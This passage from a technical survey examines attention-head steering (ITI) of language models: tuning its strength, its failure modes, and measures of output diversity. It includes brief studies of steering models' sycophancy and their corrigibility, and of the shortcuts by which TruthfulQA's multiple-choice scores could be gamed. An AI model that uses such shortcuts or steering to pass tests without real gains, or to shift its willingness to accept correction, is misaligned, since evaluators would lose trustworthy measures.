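| Li and colleagues | Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | Fine-tuned GPT-3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B chat | 66.8% → 94.5% | 99.5% → 80.6% | Fine-tuned LLaMA-2 |
| *The Truth Stays in the Family* | LLaMA-2 7B chat | 56.4% → 57.6% | 25.6% → 27.8% | GPT-5.1 |
| Sun | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66% → 68% | 69% → 65% | Llama 3.3 70B |

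The result from Cheng and colleagues resembles Vicuna's, but with a larger loss of information. The share of uninformative answers rose by 19 points, which could account for more than two-thirds of the 28-point gain in truthfulness. The true\*informative score rose from 66.5% to 76.1%. SADI, which adapts its edit to each input, scored nearly the same in that test (76.6%) but left only 1.5% of answers uninformative, compared with about 19% for inference-time intervention. Anyone concerned about repeated answers therefore needs separate figures for truthfulness and informativeness.

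The two LLaMA-2 rows show how much the scores depend on the judge. In one study, fine-tuned judges made a yes-or-no decision on each answer and rated 99.5% of the unsteered model's answers informative. In the other, GPT-5.1 rated each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unsteered average was 25.6%. These percentages measure different things, and differences in prompts and in the edits may also have contributed to the gap. Even for the original LLaMA-7B without steering, *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) reports a true\*informative score of 21.2%, compared with 30.5% in the original study. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from ITI, so comparisons are only safe within one study.

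Sun's result is weak evidence against ITI. The test used 100 questions, and the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by two or three points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The test also used no α above 5. If that α has the same units as the original, the test did not reach the strength that worked on LLaMA-7B. Still, a model that already answers most questions truthfully has less to gain from ITI, and the trade-off may begin at a lower α.

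The study's checks on other methods are useful for anyone tuning ITI. Sun trained a small add-on that adjusts the model's logits. The add-on scored 1 point above the unmodified model with one judge, 3 points below with the same judge and a different prompt, and 21 points below with another judge. On all 817 questions, it scored 2 points below the unmodified model, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

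Sun also found the trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness in contrastive decoding, which changes logits rather than activations. As its strength increased, truthfulness rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Editing attention heads is therefore not the only method that makes a model more cautious as its strength increases.

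### No single α suits every question

The α with the best average score in a sweep may be wrong for many individual questions. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ITI at α = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. LLaMA-2 chat answered some questions correctly only at low strengths and others only at high ones. It answered incorrectly at all five strengths when asked which flag is red with a gold star.

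They scored each model by the geometric mean of its truthfulness and its accuracy, so answering "I have no comment" raised only the truthfulness score. They reported the best of the five strengths for each dataset, but the gains on chat models were still small. On TruthfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model improved from 45.1 to 49.9 and the 13-billion one from 52.4 to 52.8. Vicuna fell from 43.1 without the intervention to 41.5 even at the best of the five strengths, in sharp contrast to its gain in the original study. The later team used probe weights as directions and a stricter measure of usefulness, and either could explain much of the difference.

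The direction may also be wrong for some questions. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) computed a separate false-to-true direction for each TruthfulQA question from one layer of LLaMA-2 chat. In a two-dimensional plot, many of these directions followed the average, but others pointed elsewhere or even against it. The plot can't fully represent such a high-dimensional space, but if a question's own direction does oppose the average, a larger α moves the activations further in the wrong direction.

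### Transfer beyond TruthfulQA

An edit tuned on TruthfulQA could simply teach a model to pass TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues therefore tried the TruthfulQA edit of LLaMA-7B on three other datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The scores are multiple-choice accuracy:

| Dataset | Without ITI | With ITI |
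|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.1% |

The edit slightly improved results on these tests. In the rerun by Cheng and colleagues, LLaMA-2 chat's MMLU accuracy was 60.2% both with and without ITI. However, a model can't answer "I have no comment" on a multiple-choice test, so such tests can't detect the main side effect seen on TruthfulQA.

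Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had models write their own answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and learned the directions from 1,000 examples of each dataset. Even with this advantage, the best α raised the chat models' scores by at most 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA. The much weaker GPT-2 Large rose from 32.3 to 50.4 on TriviaQA. ITI may help models most when they perform poorly to begin with.

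Tuning also can't help if the direction doesn't affect the behaviour. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested whether shifting attention heads could make a model's reasoning more accurate. The researchers varied the number of heads and the strength of the shift, chose settings on validation data and then tried them on 256 new problems. Some answers improved and others got worse, with no consistent gain. In one setting, which shifted all 22 available heads, 3 outcomes improved and 7 got worse. Shifting heads chosen for how well they separated correct from incorrect reasoning did not reliably help, and neither did shifting random heads.

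### The limits of TruthfulQA as a test

TruthfulQA's labels limit how finely anyone can tune the strength of the shift. Lin and colleagues asked an outside checker to decide which of two reference answers was true for 100 questions, and the checker disagreed with them on 7%. They estimate that people would dispute 2–6% of evaluations and warn that very small differences between models may reflect this disagreement. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. A model that learned a newer fact could lose points for it.

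Many models have probably seen the questions too. *BenchMarker* (2026), an automated audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of its TruthfulQA items online. This makes it harder to tell whether an edit brings out knowledge or memorised answers, but it does not invalidate a comparison of one model with and without steering, because both versions had the same training.

The multiple-choice scores have a separate weakness. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules, such as picking the odd one out, could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers explain in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that they wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help judges grade free-form answers. This made such tricks possible when others showed models all the options at once. Their two-option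 replacement removes these particular shortcuts.

True and false answers in the new version still differ in style. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. After they removed the pairs that contributed most to such differences, the same surface features barely separated true from false answers in the remaining 476 pairs. *BenchMarker* cautions against reading too much into tests that hide the question, because a model may pick the right answer for legitimate reasons. Filtering out such cases lowered its estimate of the share of TruthfulQA items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

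An engineer can check whether an ITI edit makes the model favor answers that begin with "No" by measuring their share at each α. If that share rises faster than the share of correct answers, the edit is changing the style of the answers.

### A tuning procedure

The questions need to be split into three groups: one to build the edit, one to choose α and K, and one to test the final choice. All answers to a question have to stay in the same group, because paraphrases of one answer would otherwise end up in different groups. Testing on a second dataset with free-form answers, not used for tuning, can then show whether the edit transfers.

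A reasonable start is α = 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 with a few values of K, followed by smaller steps around the best result. At each setting, it helps to plot these quantities against α:

| Quantity | Data | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative shares, as separate curves | Tuning questions | Truthfulness rises only as informativeness falls |
| Share of answers that are both | Tuning questions | The curve flattens or turns down |
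| Share of answers identical to the most common reply, or opening with "No" | Tuning questions | One reply or opening spreads across unrelated topics |
| CE and KL divergence | Ordinary text unrelated to the task | The curve steepens or passes a limit set in advance |

Someone should also read some of the answers at each strength α, since a judge may give a garbled answer a good mark. Anyone who needs several different answers to one question also needs to draw several samples for that question at each α.

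Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The engineer first finds the α at which the model breaks down, for instance by repeating a few tokens or ignoring the prompt, and discards all higher values. Then the engineer picks the remaining α that most increases the target behaviour while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a chosen limit.

For ITI, the share of answers that are both true and informative is a better target than the product of the separate true and informative shares, because replacing false answers with "I have no comment" can't raise it. Small differences near the best score are mostly noise, since with 400 tuning questions a share near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If α = 10 and α = 15 score within a point or two of each other, α = 10 is the safer choice because it disturbs the model less.

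The final step is to run the model once on the test questions with the chosen setting and compare it with the unsteered model, preferably using two different judges. The best of many settings will look good on the tuning questions partly by luck, so only this comparison gives a fair estimate of the gain. If the steered model isn't clearly better on the test questions, the right choice is α = 0, which means no steering.

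## When the shift misses its target

When an ITI edit fails, the model may behave as before, do the opposite of what the engineer wanted, change in some way other than the one intended, or stop giving usable answers. Each failure also distorts a test of diversity. If the edit does nothing, unchanged diversity doesn't show how steering affects diversity. If the edit makes the model refuse questions, repeated refusals can lower diversity even when the target behaviour would not.

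### Why a readable property may be hard to control

ITI ranks heads by how well a probe reads a property from them, but the effect of a shift depends on how later layers respond to it. An appendix to *RealControlBench* works this out for a vector $v$ added to the residual stream at one token. Let $s$ be any smooth score for the target behaviour, such as the logit of a wanted word minus the logit of an unwanted one. Then

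$$\Delta s = \alpha\,\langle g, v\rangle + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,M\,\alpha^2\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The gradient $g$ is the direction in the stream along which $s$ rises fastest. The term $r$ is the error, and $M$ limits how sharply the model's response can curve. For a single ITI head, $v$ is $\sigma Q\theta$, the vector the shift adds to the stream per unit of α.

A probe's accuracy depends on how cleanly the examples separate inside the head. It does not depend on $g$, so a head can have a perfect probe and no influence on the answer. The toy head from earlier shows this. Its shift adds (0.9, 1.05, −1.2) to the stream, and the effect on the target score varies with $g$:

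| Direction that raises the target score ($g$) | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +0.9 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1.2 |

The probe would be equally accurate in every row. When ITI edits several heads, their small effects add up, so heads that push in opposite directions cancel each other. The possible error grows with the square of α, so it is hard to predict the effect of a strong edit from that of a weak one.

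### No effect

*RealControlBench*, published in October 2026, includes a test of whether steering alone can make a model obey a formatting rule. The researchers took 100 questions and made a second copy of each with an added instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase". They recorded the model's activations just before it would start its answer and built steering directions from the differences between the two versions. They then steered the model on 200 new questions that contained no instruction. A response passed only if it obeyed the rule, made sense and answered the question.

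The probes found the two versions very easy to tell apart. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and for every rule more than half of them classified all 40 validation examples correctly. ITI edited only 48, so the ranking was a tie among hundreds of heads and the tie-breaking rule decided which ones to steer. The scores show how little the perfect probes were worth:

| Rule | Heads with perfect probes | Unsteered | ITI | Best residual-stream method |
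|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 745 | 0% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One sentence | 682 | 0% | 0.5% | 71% |
| No commas | 705 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Ends with a question | 643 | 16% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 650 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Failing to produce the fixed ending is weak evidence against ITI in particular, because every method that edits activations scored zero on it in all three models tested. ITI adds the same shift at every token, so it is not obvious how it could make a model write one exact sentence only at the end.

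The lowercase rule gives stronger evidence. Four methods that add a vector to the residual stream made Qwen3-8B obey it 82% to 89.5% of the time, compared with 0% for ITI's shifts in 48 heads. A constant vector can therefore produce lowercase text in this model. ITI failed even though the researchers chose each method's strength on the same 200 questions they used for the reported scores, which favors every method.

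The probes may have relied on a shortcut. The two versions of a question differ only in the added instruction, so a probe can separate them using any head that attends to those words, whether or not that head helps the model follow the instruction. The researchers did not establish which cues the probes used. Redundancy may also have contributed, since shifting 48 heads leaves about 700 others with no sign of the instruction.

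ITI did help in part of the benchmark. One task required a model to call a software tool, ask for missing details or explain that no suitable tool existed. ITI raised Gemma-2-9B's success rate on this task from 38.7% to 44.8%, but it changed the rates of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by less than one point.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. With ITI, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 81.4% to 83.2% on 280 held-out MATH500 problems, a gain of five correct answers, and from 10% to 23.3% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a gain of four. Its score fell slightly on a third set, and Llama got worse on two of the three. These mixed results agree with *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, where shifting heads brought no consistent gain.

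If the edit moves the target score no more than random shifts of the same size in the same heads, it has no detectable effect on the target. The KL divergence on the test prompts then helps to explain why. A value near zero suggests that later layers make little use of the shift, while a clearly positive value means that the shift changes the model's predictions in some other way.

An engineer can also spot trouble before steering. If hundreds of probes classify the examples perfectly, the examples are too easy to separate. Adding instructions of similar form to both copies of each question, with only one asking for the target behaviour, would remove the most obvious shortcut.

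### The opposite effect

A shift can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for heads where adding the direction that detects a concept suppresses that concept. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

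One study measured how well a head's direction detects a concept by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. The study took every head with an AUC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness, and steered it alone on multiple-choice questions at more than 40 strengths from −200 to 200. In one Qwen head, the direction for wealth-seeking had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength increased.

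The researchers found inverted heads for every combination of model and concept. They kept only the three strongest for each, so the study shows that inverted heads are easy to find but not how common they are. Earlier work described individual questions on which steering backfires, whereas in an inverted head the average effect over all questions has the wrong sign, so an engineer can correct it by reversing the shift.

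It is still unclear why these heads exist. They may dampen a concept whenever it appears. A head's activation would then reliably indicate the concept, but strengthening that activation would suppress it. Torop and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find a symptom that distinguishes inverted heads from ordinary ones and can be checked without generating any text.

Their method shifts one head and observes the heads in later layers that also detect the concept well. Each later head has its own direction, $\mu$, from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. The researchers compute how far the shift moves the later head's activation, $z$, along that direction, relative to its normal variation:

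$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\big[\langle z^{\text{after}} - z^{\text{before}},\ \mu\rangle\big]}{\mathrm{sd}\,\big[\langle z^{\text{before}},\ \mu\rangle\big]}$$

They repeat this for a range of strengths, take the slope of $\kappa_\alpha$ against α, and average the slopes over the later heads. A positive average means that the later heads move towards "concept present" as α rises, and a negative one that they move towards "concept absent". They had picked 90 heads as clear examples, half of them inverted, and the sign of the average correctly classified 81% of the 90. For Gemma on corrigibility, the calculation took 3 seconds per strength, compared with almost 3 minutes to generate answers.

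Inverted heads are a particular problem for ITI because it pushes every chosen head towards the "wanted" side. If 16 heads have equally strong effects and 5 are inverted, those 5 cancel out 5 of the other 11, leaving the net effect of only 6 heads. Raising α to compensate disturbs the model more, and part of that disturbance works against the target.

Torop and colleagues therefore built a variant of ITI that reverses the shift in every head with a negative average slope. They compared it with ordinary ITI in 30 experiments, raising and lowering each of the five concepts in each of the three models. A language model judged the free-form answers. The variant did better in 27 experiments, with relative improvements of 0.9% to 138% over ITI. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

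Correcting the signs let ITI shift Gemma's truthfulness in both intended directions. The unsteered model scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary ITI left the score at 0.71 when it was meant to raise truthfulness, and increased it to 0.75 when it was meant to lower it. With the signs corrected, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65. The test used about 400 questions, so a rise of 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance.

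For ordinary ITI on Gemma's truthfulness, the best α found in tuning was 0.25, the smallest value available. After the sign correction, it was 8. (These values are on a different scale from the α of Li and colleagues.) Repeatedly getting the weakest available edit as the best result suggests that the shift is not helping, and wrong signs are one possible cause to investigate.

The quickest check is to run the edit at both α and −α on validation questions. If the target score is higher at −α, the edit as a whole points the wrong way. This check doesn't reveal a mixture of ordinary and inverted heads whose effects cancel. Detecting that mixture requires testing heads separately or using the slopes.

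### The wrong thing moves

A better score may come from a change that has little to do with the target. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) with NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking in a boat's kitchen, for example, is expected of a chef but not of an engineer. When the researchers built their steering directions, option A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected".

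When C stands for "expected", a shift towards "expected" could make the model choose C by changing its judgement of the behaviour or merely by making the letter C more likely. To tell which, the researchers kept the edit fixed and changed what the letters meant. If A now means "expected", the edit should favour A if it changes the judgement, but still favour C if it only affects the letter.

They ran this test with an ITI-style edit on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the wanted option minus that of the unwanted one, after subtracting the effect of random shifts:

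| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Change by original letter | Change by intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as in construction) | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 7.34 | 1.71 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 6.27 | 0.14 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 6.35 | −0.56 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 6.26 | −2.19 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 6.28 | −3.05 |

The edit looks extremely effective with the original letters, where it multiplies the probability of the wanted option relative to the unwanted one by about 1,900 (a log-odds change of 7.54). When the letters change meaning, the edit still pushes the model almost as strongly towards the original letters, but its push towards the intended meaning shrinks or reverses.

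These averages cover only the models on which ITI had produced a gain with the original letters. Gao and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B. Its best head distinguished the higher of two labels from the lower with 78.5% accuracy, but even with the original letters, no combination of heads and strength produced a gain. They left the model out of the averages, which would otherwise have mixed an edit that had no effect with edits that shifted something other than their target.

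In the ITI test, A was always in the first row, B in the second and C in the third, so the results can't separate the effect of the letter from that of its position. For CAA, the researchers separated the two by shuffling the rows and replacing A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. In all four models, the effect followed the original letter, or its counterpart in the new set, more than the row, though in Qwen it followed the intended meaning most. The effect was weaker with the new symbols, so part of it was specific to A, B and C.

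The likely cause is that the researchers recorded the activations just before the answer, when the model had already read the options and was about to produce a letter. When they took the CAA direction from the end of the scenario instead, before the question and options appeared, the push towards the original letters fell by 98.3%. The push towards the intended meaning, already small, also fell, so removing the letter from the direction did not reveal a hidden ability to steer the judgement.

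An edit sometimes follows the intended meaning of an answer more than its letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, CAA did so on average under all five new assignments. Testing an edit is the only way to know which one it follows.

The TruthfulQA edit by Li and colleagues can't have learned option letters, because its examples were plain questions and answers. It could have learned phrasing instead, such as the extra negations in true answers. But an edit that favoured certain option letters would mislead a diversity experiment based on multiple-choice questions. If it pushed every answer towards C, diversity across prompts would fall even if the model's judgements had not become more alike.

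Changing the answer labels while keeping the edit fixed is a useful check on any multiple-choice test, and so is testing the edit on free-form answers. Gao and colleagues applied published CAA directions to two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal direction made the models much more likely to choose the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy direction did not increase sycophancy on multiple-choice questions but raised it by 1.1 points on a 10-point scale in free text.

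### Too strong a push

A shift can reach its target and still damage other aspects of the answer. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used ITI to change the political leaning of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and the best probe reached 90% accuracy. They then shifted 256 heads, a quarter of the total, with a strength of α = 25. Measured roughly as the number of heads times α, this edit is about nine times as large as the one Li and colleagues chose for LLaMA-7B.

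The researchers tested the edit on the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements, and used 11 wordings of the prompt. In English, the model's position moved as intended with every wording. The same vectors, built from English texts, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in some languages many responses no longer answered the question:

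| Language | Unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

According to the table's caption, the figures are average numbers of irrelevant or refused answers, but elsewhere in the paper the authors treat similar figures as percentages. The 32.8 for Turkish is therefore either about half of the 62 statements or about a third. Either is far too many to ignore, and someone who tested only English would have missed the problem.

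The strength at which steering starts to fail depends on the language and the direction of steering. Steering Turkish answers towards conservative views at the same α caused almost no refusals. In Slovenian, irrelevant answers under liberal steering rose from 1.1 to 11.5 when α went from 25 to 30. In French, conservative steering produced fewer irrelevant answers at 30 than at 20, so the damage doesn't always increase with α. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of training data per language may be responsible.

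The study used greedy decoding, so it provides no information about within-prompt diversity. It also did not measure how similar the irrelevant answers were to each other. If many were variations on one refusal, across-prompt diversity would have dropped sharply in Turkish while hardly changing in English.

An edit that is too strong can cause refusals, and it can also make answers incoherent, as in the persona experiments of *What Can We Actually Steer?*. To catch both problems, an engineer can count refused, irrelevant and incoherent answers separately at each α, for each direction of the push, and for every language people will use and every type of question they will ask.

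### Sycophancy and a few useful heads

Selecting heads by probe accuracy can also find ones where intervention works. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B first answered a TruthfulQA question. The user then expressed doubt, with phrases such as "are you sure?", and the model answered again. The researchers counted how often a correct first answer became an incorrect second one.

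They trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model retracted a correct answer from those in which it kept it. They ranked heads by probe accuracy and shifted the best ones away from sycophancy along the probe weights, not the mass mean shift. For comparison, they steered the MLPs and the residual stream in the same way. These are the shares of correct answers that the models abandoned:

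| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The accuracy of the first answers hardly changed, so editing the heads did not reduce flips by making those answers worse. The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Llama's flips fell from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84, while Gemma's fell from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a drop that could easily be chance.

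The same settings also reduced flips on two other sets of questions. On MMLU, the share fell from 52.0% to 44.4% for Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% for Llama. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell by about 1 percentage point for Gemma and 7 for Llama.

Here too, steering failed where a probe was accurate. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, but steering the stream did not change the flip rate. This is the reverse of the lowercase test, in which residual-stream methods worked and ITI did not. So neither the residual stream nor the attention heads are the right place to intervene for every target.

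Editing the sycophancy heads may have worked because of the information they carry. Genadi and colleagues compared Gemma's 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the second spread its attention over the whole dialogue. Retracting an answer depends on information from the objection, which reaches the new answer through attention. This evidence is only correlational, but it gives a better reason to edit those heads than probe accuracy alone.

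The published examples suggest that the edit changed the substance of the answers more than their tone. When asked whether the Stegosaurus or humans lived closer in time to the T-Rex, the unsteered model apologised and switched to the wrong answer, while the steered model apologised just as profusely but repeated the right one. Second answers to unrelated questions open with similar apologies, both with and without steering. Researchers who tested only the steered model for diversity could wrongly attribute these stock openings to the edit.

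Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction like that of Li and colleagues made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not change the rate of flips. Only about a third of the 32 best heads for truthfulness were also among the 32 best for sycophancy. Targets that sound closely related can therefore need different edits and should be tested separately.

### Choosing heads by their effect

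Instead of using probe accuracy, researchers can rank heads by changing each one and measuring the effect on the answer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target. One prompt might ask for an answer about time in prose, and the other for an answer in verse. The model first responds to both prompts.

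The researchers then run the model on the prose prompt again, but replace the output of one head with what that head produced for the verse prompt. They compute how probable the model now finds each of the two responses:

$$\mathrm{IE}(\text{head}) = \ln p(\text{verse response}) - \ln p(\text{prose response})$$

Both probabilities come from the run with the replaced head. A high value means that the head's output makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. Each head's score is the average of this value over many pairs of prompts, and the engineer steers the heads with the highest scores. A head that detects the word "verse" in the prompt but doesn't affect the response scores no better than a head that does nothing.

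This procedure needs a separate run for every head and every pair, which would be more than 50,000 runs for LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads and 50 pairs. A faster version, called attribution patching, estimates each effect by multiplying the gradient of the same score, taken at the head's output, by the difference between the head's activations for the two prompts. This is the product $\langle g, v\rangle$ from the beginning of this section, with the gradient measured instead of ignored. For each pair, it covers all the heads with two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients).

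Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared their rankings with ITI's ranking by probe accuracy and with a random choice of heads. They used three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: getting the model to refuse requests, give less sycophantic feedback, and write in verse. They combined every ranking with the same three ways of steering, so differences in the results reflect the choice of heads, not the vector. They tried shares of heads from 1% to 100% and strengths from 1 to 10, for a total of 16,200 experimental settings.

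When the researchers steered a small share of the heads, choosing them by causal effect consistently worked better than choosing them by probe accuracy or at random. The gradient version, which takes less compute, performed as well as the full procedure. The original ITI experiments lacked this comparison, which counts against probe accuracy as the default way to choose heads. It doesn't show how much ITI itself would improve, because the researchers applied their vectors to the tokens of the prompt, while ITI shifts activations as the model generates its answer.

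Ranking heads by their effect identifies those that have no influence and those that push the wrong way, which score even lower. But it doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing. In the NormBank experiments, Gao and colleagues built a residual-stream direction from the gradients of the answer letters' logits. This direction pushed towards the original letters nearly twice as strongly as ordinary CAA did, because its score measured the letters. Scoring whole responses avoids that problem, but a verse response and a prose response also differ in length, vocabulary and stock phrases, and a head can score highly by changing any of them.

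## Measuring output diversity

To test whether an ITI edit makes answers more alike, a researcher samples answers with and without the edit and compares how varied the two sets are. The result depends on the sampling method and the measure of diversity. The choice of measure matters because two answers can share most of their words and contradict each other, or share no words and mean the same thing.

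### Designing the comparison

The steered and unsteered models need the same prompts, temperature, other sampling settings, number of answers and length limit. The prompts have to match word for word. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), rewording the prompts was enough to raise measured diversity across twelve topics and fifteen models. A different system prompt for the steered model could therefore hide an effect of the intervention or create a false one.

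Measuring within-prompt diversity requires sampling several answers per prompt. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, drew 10 answers to each of 500 inputs. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, drew 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts. Sampling more answers per prompt reveals rarer answers, and using more prompts makes the average diversity across prompts more reliable.

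The researcher computes the chosen measure for each prompt, subtracts the unedited model's score from the edited model's, and averages the differences. Sumita and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their averages by drawing 10,000 random samples of their 500 inputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would make a result look more certain than it is, because ten answers to the same prompt have a lot in common.

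For across-prompt diversity, the researcher takes one answer to each prompt and computes the measure on the whole set. Sampling from this set with replacement doesn't work because it duplicates answers, which makes the set look less diverse. Drawing random subsets without replacement avoids this problem.

A useful control is to shift the same heads by the same amount in random directions. If diversity falls as much as it does with the real edit, the loss probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the target behaviour. The two shifts need the same length, ασ, in each head. Using the same α doesn't guarantee this, because σ depends on the direction. Li and colleagues tried random directions, but they tuned α separately for each type of direction, so their test is not a matched control.

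A random shift of the same length as the edit may change the model's predictions less than the edit does, as the low KL divergence for random directions on LLaMA-7B suggests. A second control can therefore increase the random shift until its KL divergence matches that of the edit. This control tests whether any equally large change in the model's predictions would also make the answers more alike.

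### Counting different answers

When answers are short, the researcher can simply count them, after making sure that "Dog", "a dog" and "dogs" count as the same answer. The distinct share is the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. It doesn't take into account how often each answer appears, but entropy does. If $p_i$ is the share of samples that give answer $i$, the entropy is

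$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and highest when every answer is different. Its exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) explains that ecologists use this quantity as the effective number of species in a population. For answers, an effective number of 4 means the set is as varied as one with four equally common answers.

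Suppose a model answers "Name a good pet" ten times before an edit and ten times after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 7 |
| cat | 3 | 2 |
| rabbit | 1 | 1 |
| hamster | 1 | 0 |
| parrot | 1 | 0 |
| **Distinct share** | 50% | 30% |
| **Entropy** | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| **Effective number** | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The entropy before the edit is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.42, so the effective number is $e^{1.42}$, or about 4.1. All three measures fall here, but they don't always agree. If the edited model had answered "dog" six times and named each of the other four pets once, the distinct share would have stayed at 50%, while the effective number would have fallen to 3.4.

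Two sets of ten answers can differ this much by chance, so the test needs many prompts. Entropy estimated from a small sample also tends to be too low, because the sample misses rare answers. The error is usually larger for the more varied model, so a small sample can make a loss of diversity look smaller than it is.

### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding would hide the entire loss of diversity in the pet example. The model would answer "dog" all ten times both before and after the edit, so the distinct share would stay at 10%, the entropy at 0 and the effective number at 1.

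The original evaluation of ITI could not have detected even a complete loss of within-prompt diversity, because Li and colleagues scored only one greedy answer to each question. They averaged some results over several random seeds, but a new seed can't change a greedy answer unless it changes the edit itself. Their multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of fixed reference answers, and their CE and KL figures come from web text.

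The greedy answers contain some information about across-prompt diversity, such as the growing number of "I have no comment" replies. Li and colleagues say that ITI did not drastically change the text's style, but they did not measure how similar the answers were to each other. Testing within-prompt diversity on the same benchmark, with ten samples per question, would take 8,170 answers from each version of the model.

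### Comparing the wording

Longer answers are rarely identical, so counting distinct answers says little about them. Lexical measures look for repeated words and phrases instead. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2, which count different single words and different pairs of neighbouring words. For sequences of $n$ words, the general form is

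$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The answers "Get a dog" and "Get a cat" contain six words, four of them distinct, so their distinct-1 is 0.67. The measure pools all the answers, so repetition within a single answer lowers it just as repetition between answers does.

Self-BLEU compares each answer only with the others. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, built it from BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. For $M$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$,

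$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_m;\ \{y_k\}_{k\neq m}\big)$$

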